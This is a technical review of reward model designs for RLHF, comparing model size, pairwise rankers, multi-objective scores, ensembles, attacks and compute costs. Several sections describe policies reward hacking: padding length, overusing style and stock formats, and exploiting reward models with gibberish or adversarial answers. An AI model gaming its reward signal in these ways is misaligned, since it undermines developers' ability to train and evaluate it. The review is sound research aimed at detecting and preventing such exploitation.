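To find out how much of ArmoRM's gain came from its size, researchers would need to compare reward models that differ only in size. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3 would be a good start, since they were trained on the same data. Each could rank the same five answers to every prompt, and researchers could then train a copy of the same policy on each set of labels. If the 0.6-billion-parameter model's labels produced a policy almost as good as the 8-billion-parameter model's did, size would probably explain little of the gain.

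That test would cover only models that score one answer at a time, and size might matter less when a model can compare two. A fuller experiment would need eight reward models, covering every combination of:

- 0.6 or 8 billion parameters
- one or two answers read at a time
- one overall score or several separate ones

All eight reward models would need base models from the same family, the same training answers and labels, and the same limit on answer length. If the labels included both choices and ratings, as HelpSteer2's do, the single-score models would also need to train on both, or they would learn from less information.

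Researchers would have to tune the learning rate and loss settings for each set of labels and repeat each run several times, since halving the learning rate changed SimPO's result as much as changing the reward model did. Human judges and tests with fixed answers would show whether any gain went beyond GPT-4's preferences. Repeating the experiment with a policy from another model family would test whether the reward models only help policies that resemble them.

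## How each design holds up when a policy optimizes against it

Reward model benchmarks use answers that other models wrote in advance, so they can miss overoptimization, which develops as the policy changes. Developers had often seen overoptimization before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it carefully, and many later studies copy that paper's set-up.

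### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so the three OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

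The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. One prompt in the best-of-N runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", but from 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored the tornado sentence 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single prompts are noisy, though. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes that got a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

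Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed two simple curves. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

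KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

The best-of-N curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 or about 147 answers. The last column of the table gives the results for β = 0.20.

| Answers (N) | KL | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
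| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Cutting β by 20% raises the peak by 25% and moves it from about 147 answers to about 1,400. The shape of the curve is well supported because Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every size, so only β differed. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 to about 20, so the policy can change much more before its answers get worse.

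Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is random noise. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. This noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

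More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Weak evidence suggested that two reward models with the same loss on unseen pairs are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL as the smaller one, which is mildly encouraging for training a large policy with a small reward model.

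*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* works out how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In its theory, the possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the useful KL by only log 100, or about 4.6. The experiments matched the predicted effect of M closely, but they used best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning instead of training a policy.

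Both studies used proxies that rate one answer at a time with a single score. They also used another reward model as the standard of quality, so the curves leave out mistakes people make when labeling answers.

### One policy and reward models of four sizes

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested the effect of reward model size on a newer policy. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using 82,000 preference pairs. They then used reward models from this range to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Each reward model returned a single score, so the experiment tests size separately from the use of multiple objectives.

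The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Its Arena-Hard score was much worse under style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and the style-controlled score was the highest of the group. Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, was about 3% higher than with the smallest reward model, while coding results differed by less than 1%.

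RewardBench scores gave little indication of this. The smallest reward model scored 92.0 and the largest 95.2, and the team found that a higher score didn't always mean a better Arena-Hard result. They think resistance to reward hacking matters more once RewardBench scores are above 90. They also found that the smaller reward models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality.

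This is good evidence for large reward models but weaker evidence for ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and is close in size to the reward model that did worst here. Its verbosity correction may help it resist padding better than a plain Bradley-Terry model of that size, unless the policy moves towards answers for which the correction is too weak.

### Keeping training stable with a weaker reward model

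Developers can partly make up for a small reward model by changing the training method. The three techniques Wang and colleagues used with their 7-billion-parameter reward model included a KL penalty and a sequence-level loss. The sequence-level loss weakens the pull towards longer answers by averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. If one answer has 900 tokens and another has 100, the longer one gets 90% of the weight under the usual token-level loss but only half under a sequence-level loss.

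The third technique, reward shaping, limits the effect of extreme scores. It measures how many standard deviations each reward is from the average for its group of answers, then applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. An answer 1 standard deviation above average gets 0.76, and one 2.5 above average gets 0.99. This reduces the ratio between the two from 2.5 to about 1.3.

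The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before training collapsed.

| Method with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Training steps | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control | AIME25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty and token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty and sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss and reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

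All three runs had the KL penalty, so the increase from 350 to 950 steps came from the other two techniques. Reward shaping raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 and AIME25 accuracy by 2. During some of the extra steps, the policy may have learned to raise its judge scores through style.

These techniques were unnecessary with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. A policy trained with it scored 90.0 on Arena-Hard with all three techniques and 91.0 with none. But this was a different and much stronger policy, with 8 billion parameters, so the gap between 51 and 91 doesn't measure the benefit of a larger reward model.

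Training against even the largest reward model caused problems. The team used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out maths prompts after an early run with them lowered AIME25 accuracy by 2%. After training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, one 8-billion-parameter policy fell from 66.3% to 45.5% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as word limits. The team attributes the drop partly to the reward model favouring qualities that conflict with strict instructions. Later training with program-checked rewards raised the score above its original level.

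### Groups of small reward models

Several small reward models might do the work of one large one if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles, or groups, of five. The members had the same training data and settings but different random seeds. The team compared three ways to combine their scores:

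- the average
- the lowest score, which protects the policy as long as one member isn't fooled
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, λ × (variance of the scores)

Here is a made-up example with λ set to 0.5:

| Answer | Scores from the five members | Average | Lowest score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer that fools one member | 6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

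The average still favours the bad answer because one member's score is so high. The other two methods favour the good one.

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-N, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members prevented overoptimization in these runs, even with up to 12,500 answers to choose from. Plain averaging did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

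Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious methods reduced it, but they needed a small KL penalty to stop it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the policy's gains. Ensembles with four members usually did almost as well as those with five, so adding more members would probably help little.

The benefits of ensembles and of size added up, because five 1.3-billion-parameter reward models still outperformed one. Coste and colleagues didn't compare the five with a single 6.5-billion-parameter reward model, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble beats one large model of the same total size. They argue that ensembles are cheaper because a larger reward model would first need a larger pretrained language model. That matters less to a developer who can download the larger language model, and an ensemble still requires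 training and storing five reward models and running all five on every answer.

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They built five reward models on each of five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers to a summarization or chat prompt, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

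Ensembles of reward models resisted reward hacking better than single reward models, and they did best when each member was pretrained from a different seed rather than built on the same pretrained model. But pretraining several language models is expensive, and even these ensembles didn't stop the hacking. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for overall summary quality made them too long, and chat policies overused stock formats. All the members of an ensemble rewarded the same habits, so the problem couldn't be detected from their average or lowest score.

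Combining scores from Bradley-Terry models also requires care, because each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. The lowest score might then come from the model with the lowest constant. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. Models trained on ratings don't need this fix.

Later work has tried to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some ensembles whose members share a backbone and others that average the parameters of several reward models into one. It also cites a finding that LoRA ensembles, in which each member has its own small set of trainable adjustments, work better against reward hacking than ensembles whose members share everything except the final layer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization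 with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that LoRA ensembles still take extra memory and computation, and proposes estimating a single reward model's uncertainty instead.

These findings matter for multi-objective models too. ArmoRM's 19 scores come from one frozen backbone, so they resemble the least compute-intensive kind of ensemble, and they may well share the backbone's mistakes. They also measure different qualities, so a large gap between two of them doesn't mean that the model is uncertain, since an answer can be clear but wrong.

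### Reworded answers and deliberate attacks

Small changes in wording can mislead a reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of existing tests in ways that should not change the correct choice. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some scored well below random guessing on certain changes. Their high scores on the original tests may come partly from overfitting. Training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category and also helped with other kinds of change.

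*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looked for bad answers that get high scores. Its method, Adv-RM, found them for all three leading reward models it attacked: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Neither size nor separate scores for different objectives therefore made a reward model safe from attack. Each model had its own weaknesses, and bad answers that got high scores from one of the Nvidia models didn't get them from the other. This is encouraging for ensembles, since an attack on one member might fail against another built differently.

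Better training data doesn't remove the problem either. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The model gave GPT-5's reference answers an average score of 17.5, but gave two sets of gibberish averages of 33.6 and 43.8. A policy that starts out fluent and is kept close to that starting point by a KL penalty is unlikely to end up producing gibberish, but the result shows how badly a top reward model can misjudge text unlike its training data.

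### What separate scores can reveal

The attack on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward shows that separate scores don't prevent exploitation, though they may make some of it easier to spot. Suppose a policy's average ratings change like this during training, with Nvidia's recommended weights:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.64 |
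| Late | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.88 |

A developer who sees only the reward would conclude that the policy has improved. The separate scores show that it has become less accurate and now uses more technical language. The developer could then lower the weight on complexity or stop the run. The separate scores help only if the correctness score is still reliable. If the policy has learned to write false claims that the reward model rates as correct, all the scores can look good.

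Learning from ratings may also make a reward model more robust, as the tests of two-headed models suggested. But there seems to be no published experiment that optimizes a policy against two large reward models that differ only in whether they return one score or several. Until someone runs one, the case for separate scores here depends on their use in monitoring.

Pairwise rankers are harder to monitor. If a ranker compares a policy's answers only with one another, their average win rate is always 50%, even if every answer is getting worse. To detect a change, a developer has to compare new answers with answers from a fixed earlier version of the policy. The developer also has to check them with a different judge, in case the policy is exploiting the ranker's errors.

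### Labelling once or training continuously

The risk of exploitation depends on how often the policy can adapt to the reward model's mistakes. When a developer uses a reward model once to label a fixed dataset, the policy cannot adapt to them at all. Picking the best of five answers, as Snorkel AI did in each round with PairRM, also optimizes only weakly against the reward model. It corresponds to a KL of 0.8, compared with 4 at the peak in the first hypothetical example above. The developer can also inspect the labels before training, for example by checking how often the chosen answer is the longer one.

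A policy trained on fixed labels still learns any consistent bias in them, such as a preference for long answers. Training on the labels can also take the policy much further from its starting point than the selection did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO.

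In continuous training with PPO or GRPO, the reward model scores new answers at every step, so the policy can keep building on any undeserved reward. Results from deliberate attacks on reward models are most relevant to this kind of training, because the attacks also search for answers that score too highly. Snorkel AI and SPPO train in repeated rounds, so the policy can still build on what PairRM rewarded earlier, but less often, because PairRM evaluates new answers only once per round.

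Developers can reduce the risk by collecting new labels during training and updating the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of total distance d into k equal parts, with a new reward model for each:

extra gold score = β × d × log k

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single run to a distance of 4 ends with a gold score of 1.23. Two runs of distance 2, with the reward model retrained on new labels in between, reach 2.61. These figures assume that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the runs are too short. SPPO's three rounds don't get this benefit, because they all use the same PairRM. Coste and colleagues also kept their reward models fixed, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining them on new labels.

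## What each design costs to run

A small pairwise ranker uses little compute per run, but it has to run many more times than a large model that scores each answer alone. Which uses less compute in total depends mainly on how many answers a developer wants to rank.

### Counting the computation

For every token it processes, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. One run through the model, called a forward pass, therefore takes about

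operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

LLM-Blender's PairRM accepts inputs up to about the length of a 200-token prompt with two 400-token answers. At that length, a ranker with 0.4 billion parameters processes the prompt and both answers, or 1,000 tokens, in 0.8 trillion operations per pass. A scorer with 8 billion parameters, such as ArmoRM, processes the prompt and one answer, or 600 tokens, in 9.6 trillion operations per pass, 12 times as many.

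Ranking N answers takes N passes with the scorer and N(N − 1) with the ranker, which compares every pair in both orders. One scorer pass uses as much compute as 12 ranker passes, so the totals are equal at 13 answers. The table gives the totals in trillions of operations.

| Answers (N) | 0.4B ranker, every pair in both orders | 0.4B ranker, one bubble-sort run | 8B scorer | 340B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
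| 5 | 16 | 6 | 48 | 2,040 |
| 13 | 125 | 19 | 125 | 5,304 |
| 16 | 192 | 24 | 154 | 6,528 |
| 64 | 3,226 | 101 | 614 | 26,112 |

The ranker needs a third as much computation as the scorer for 5 answers and more than five times as much for 64. For up to 510 answers, full ranking with the small model takes less computation than scoring with a model the size of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

For a prompt of x tokens and answers of y tokens, the break-even point is

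N = 1 + (scorer's parameters / ranker's parameters) × (x + y) / (x + 2y)

The last fraction is between 1/2 and 1, so the break-even point for these two models is always between 11 and 21 answers. It falls further if the scorer processes the prompt once and reuses the result for every answer, as left-to-right models can. In the example, the ranker would then use more compute than the scorer for 10 or more answers.

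A bubble-sort run finds only the best answer and takes 2(N − 1) passes. With 13 answers, the ranker then uses about 6.5 times less compute than the scorer. Bubble sort adds a delay, though, because each comparison has to wait for the winner of the previous one. Jiang and colleagues point out that the passes for a full ranking don't depend on one another, so a developer with enough hardware can run them all at once. For 13 answers, a full ranking takes 156 simultaneous passes, while bubble sort takes 12 successive rounds of two passes each.

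The ranker needs little compute only because it is small. An 8-billion-parameter ranker would need 320 trillion operations to compare 5 answers in full, nearly seven times as many as a scorer of the same size. Returning several scores adds almost no compute, because the layers that ArmoRM adds for this are tiny compared with its backbone.

### The reward model's share of a training run

The same rule gives a first estimate of how much computation a reward model adds to training. When an 8-billion-parameter policy is trained with GRPO, generating an answer takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Training on the answer takes about 6, because computing the updates takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is about 8 operations for each of the 8 billion parameters, or 64 billion per answer token, before any scoring.

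An 8-billion-parameter scorer adds 2 × 8 = 16 billion floating-point operations per token, or 20% of the new total. A 0.4-billion-parameter ranker that compares all ordered pairs in a group of eight answers processes each answer in 14 of the 56 passes, so it uses 14 × 2 × 0.4 = 11.2 billion operations per answer token.

| Reward model | Operations per answer token (billions) | Share of total (%) |
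|---|---|---|
| 0.4B scorer | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.4B ranker, all ordered pairs in a group of eight | 11.2 | 15 |
| 8B scorer | 16 | 20 |
| 72B scorer | 144 | 69 |
| 340B scorer | 680 | 91 |

In a group of 16, the ranker's share would rise to 27%, while the scorers' shares would stay the same. So even a ranker one-twentieth the size of the policy can use a noticeable share of the compute in GRPO if it compares every response in the group with every other.

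These estimates leave out the 200-token prompt, which would change the shares only slightly, to 21% for the 8-billion-parameter scorer and 14% for the ranker. A reference model for the KL penalty, the same size as the policy, would add another 16 billion operations per token and lower the two shares to 17% and 12%. The rule also ignores the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. That computation grows faster than the length of the input, so leaving it out favors the ranker, which has the longer input.

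The largest omission is memory speed. A policy writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to fetch the policy's parameters from memory for each token. A scorer processes a finished answer in one pass, so the GPU fetches its parameters once for all 400 tokens. Generation can therefore take much longer than scoring, even with the same number of operations. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *OPPO* that generation used less than 40% of the GPUs' capacity.

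### What timed runs show

In most timed runs, generation takes up most of each step. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports a share of more than 68%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough times for one PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter model, and reward scoring takes about a tenth of the total.

*RELACE* (2026) measures a similar operation more precisely. It trains a shopping agent and runs a forward pass over the agent's finished actions, rather than using a reward model, to estimate how much each action contributed. That pass accounted for 8% of the time.

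In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a language model checked answers against a list of written criteria, and this grading took longer than generation and the policy update combined.

| Run | What does the scoring | Scoring (seconds per step) | Generation | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Reward model | 5–8 | 30–45 | 8–12 |
| *RELACE* | Forward pass over finished actions | 6.9 | 49.2 | 9.0 |
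| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | Language model with written criteria | 60 | 40 | 15 |

A lighter grader cut the 60 seconds to 18 with only a slight loss of quality. Computing verifiable rewards takes much less time than running any learned reward model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a run in which computing them took about 11 seconds over 150 steps.

How a developer uses the hardware also affects training time. Yan and colleagues gave one GPU to a 7-billion-parameter reward model and seven to the policy. They sent the reward model each answer in chunks, so that it processed one chunk while the policy wrote the next, rather than sitting idle until the answer was finished, as it normally would. This alone cut the time needed to reach a given reward from 4,200 minutes to 3,500 with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and from 13,000 minutes to 10,000 with a 3-billion-parameter policy.

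The time savings of 17% and 23% suggest that scoring had accounted for at least that share of training time, and that the share is larger when the reward model is larger than the policy. The two runs used different GPUs, so they are only roughly comparable. The technique also suits left-to-right scorers better than PairRM, whose encoder needs the complete answer before it can start.

Checking a policy with a second, larger reward model also adds computing time. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), four rounds of training took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring the results with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model took another 18.

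### Memory and small machines

Parameters usually take two bytes each, so PairRM needs about 0.8 GB of memory, ArmoRM 16 GB, a 70-billion-parameter model 140 GB and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward 680 GB. Holding Nemotron's parameters would take at least nine GPUs with 80 GB each. The reward model is frozen while the policy trains, but the policy commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter because the developer also has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages. An 8-billion-parameter reward model therefore adds only 16 GB to the 128 GB needed for a policy of the same size, while a 340-billion-parameter one adds 680 GB.

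A small reward model can run on a laptop. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) timed an OpenAssistant reward model that uses the same encoder as PairRM but scores one answer at a time. The inputs averaged 221 tokens. On a laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory, the median time per answer was 19 to 63 milliseconds, depending on the software. On the laptop's main processor, it was 336 to 629 milliseconds.

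PairRM's input in the earlier example is about 4.5 times as long. If time grows in proportion to length, comparing 5 answers in full would take about 1.7 seconds on that GPU with the fastest software and about 30 seconds on the processor. That is fast enough to label a small dataset overnight but slow for a chatbot whose user is waiting.

Careless set-up can waste much of a small model's advantage. Developers often process several answers in a batch and pad the short ones to match the longest. When Pulipaka and colleagues did this with batches of eight, the GPU's speed fell from 40 answers a second to 10. Grouping answers of similar length raised it to 54. They also tried loading several copies of the model, but four copies ran far more slowly than one shared copy, and five ran out of memory.

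Pan argues that such savings matter most after training. RLHF runs a large reward model only during training, so the developer can spread that computation over every later use of the policy. A service that generates several answers to each request and shows the best one has to run the reward model on every request. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and 16 answers per request, generation takes about 106 trillion operations. Scoring the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 154 trillion, while using a bubble-sort run with the small ranker instead adds 24 trillion.

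### The price of reasoning

Generative reward models that reason before judging are much slower than either design. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) timed several models on two H100 GPUs. Their model, BR-RM, picks the few qualities that matter most for a prompt, notes possible problems in the answers, then rereads the answers with those problems in mind. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB (a benchmark of everyday tasks).

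| Model | Size (parameters) | Output | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 reward model | 7 billion | One score | 0.015 | 73.9 |
| INF Tech's model | 70 billion | One score | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 | 7 billion | Reasoning, then a verdict | 5.1 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 | 32 billion | Reasoning, then a verdict | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| BR-RM | 8 billion | Two rounds of reasoning | 9.5 | 82.6 |
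| BR-RM | 14 billion | Two rounds of reasoning | 15.9 | 84.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 takes 340 times as long as the InternLM2 model and is no more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter BR-RM scores 3.8 points higher than INF Tech's model but takes 38 times as long. Adding a third or fourth round of reasoning made the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM less accurate.

Better training data can improve accuracy with less computation at run time. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter version of BR-RM scores 85.0, only 2.4 points more than the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same base, which generates no text. The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than both versions of BR-RM.

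Judges and scorers differ more in speed than in computation. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads the prompt and two answers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 32 trillion operations, compared with 19 trillion for a scorer of the same size that processes the two answers separately. The judge is slow because it needs a separate pass through the model for each token it writes. A GPU can recover some of the lost time by handling many judgements together.

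This may be one reason published comparisons vary so widely. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reward models for reasoning, list a comparison in which a generative model took 92.5 seconds per 1,000 samples, about five times as long as the 18.7 seconds an ordinary one took. They also list times for the two kinds of model in *RLBFF*: less than 0.1 seconds per task for one and more than 10 seconds for the other.

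Jiao and colleagues argue that the delay matters less in asynchronous training, where the policy can keep learning while the judge evaluates answers. That shortens the wait, but the judge still occupies GPUs that could be generating answers.

### What the labels cost

Multi-objective models also need more detailed labels. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of what ratings and simple preferences cost to collect, but counting the labels gives a rough estimate of the work. In HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer on five qualities, so each pair of answers needed at least 30 ratings. If three people had only chosen the better answer, each pair would have needed three choices. Over the dataset's 10,681 pairs, that is about 320,000 ratings compared with 32,000 choices.

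Collecting ten ratings for a pair of answers probably costs much less than ten times as much as collecting one choice, because labellers have to read both answers and check the facts in either case. Suppose reading and checking take 5 minutes per pair, each rating takes 15 seconds and a choice takes 30. A labeller then spends 7.5 minutes on the ten ratings and 5.5 minutes on the choice, so the ratings cost about 36% more. For short answers that take a minute to read and check, they would cost more than twice as much. These times are hypothetical, and the comparison excludes the cost of training labellers and of ratings the developer discards. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of theirs, which roughly doubles the price of each rating kept.

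On Nvidia's matched data, pairwise choices marked with the strength of the preference worked about as well as ratings of five qualities, so the cheaper pairwise labels seem to be enough for a developer who only wants a single accurate score. A developer who wants to monitor or reweight correctness and verbosity separately needs ratings of each.

When a language model provides the feedback, detailed ratings cost little more than a choice between two answers, unless the model also explains each rating. The model has to process both answers in either case, and writing five numbers instead of one adds only a few tokens.

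Producing finer labels can still take up most of the computation. Some reward models score every step of a solution, and developers often label their training data by generating many continuations from each step and checking which reach a correct answer. Liu and colleagues report that, for one such model, building the data took about 2,457 GPU-hours and training took 120. Another team used a more efficient labelling method to cut this kind of work from 20 days to 10 hours on eight GPUs.

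## Fitting each design into a training pipeline

Some training methods can use a pairwise ranker's comparisons directly. Others need a score for each answer, so a developer who uses a ranker with them must also choose how to convert its comparisons into scores.

### Methods that need only an order

Best-of-N and DPO need only the order of the answers. DPO's loss is

loss = −log σ(β × log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

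Here π is the probability that the policy writes an answer, π_ref is the same probability for the frozen reference copy, and β controls how far the policy drifts from that copy. The formula contains no reward, so PairRM fits DPO directly. Margins can still help before training. For example, the developer can drop pairs where the ranker's confidence is below 60%.

REBEL, a method that Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, build on, also uses the size of the gap. The policy writes two answers, a and b, and training reduces

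loss = ((1/η) × [log(π_new(a) / π_old(a)) − log(π_new(b) / π_old(b))] − [r(a) − r(b)])²

If η is 0.5 and a's reward is 0.4 higher than b's, training pushes the ratio of a's probability to b's toward about 1.2 times its previous value. Only the difference in reward matters, so a ranker's margin could replace that difference without further conversion.

### Win rates within a group

PPO and GRPO need a reward for every answer. With GRPO, a developer can compare all the answers in a group with each other and use each answer's average chance of winning as its reward. Here is a made-up example with four answers, where each comparison is averaged over both orders. The last two columns show the credit GRPO gives each answer, which is how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average.

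| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win rate | Credit from win rate | Credit from wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | – | 0.75 | 0.47 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | – | 0.18 | −1.54 | −1.34 |

Answer A's win rate is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.73. Counting only wins gives the answers scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which penalizes C more even though it lost narrowly to B.

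Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences in win rate when the answers are equally good. If the win rates were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the top answer would get a credit of 1.41, more than A gets in the table. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes this problem with pointwise scores, which bunch together as a policy improves, so that GRPO amplifies noise. Win rates have the same problem, and PairRM's baseless preferences between similar answers would make it worse.

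Mixing win rates with other rewards needs care too. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) that GRPO gives a win rate K/(K − 1) times its intended weight in a group of K answers. An ordinary reward loses some weight because each answer's own reward is part of the average that GRPO subtracts. A win rate loses none because the group's average win rate is always 0.5. It counts for a third more than a safety score with the same nominal weight in groups of four, and a seventh more in groups of eight. GRPO underweights a bonus for differing from the other answers, which keeps only a third of its weight in groups of four and none in groups of two.

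### Comparison with a reference answer

Comparing every new answer with one reference answer takes two runs per answer, however large the group. ByteDance's researchers combined this with PPO in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, published in April 2025. Their reward model is a language model that reads both answers and gives the probability of "yes" or "no" when asked whether the first is better. The reward for a new answer is

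reward = ½ × [P(yes, with the new answer first) + P(no, with the reference first)]

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a reward of 0.7. A new answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, because the two probabilities then add up to 1.

The reward also levels off as an answer's lead over the reference grows. Moving from a tie to a lead of 1 in log-odds raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. The policy earns little extra reward for improving answers that already beat the reference, which should discourage reward hacking. A pointwise scorer can offer the same protection if the developer applies the logistic function to the difference between its scores for the new answer and the reference.

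The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO and with their pairwise version:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Pairwise PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
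| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

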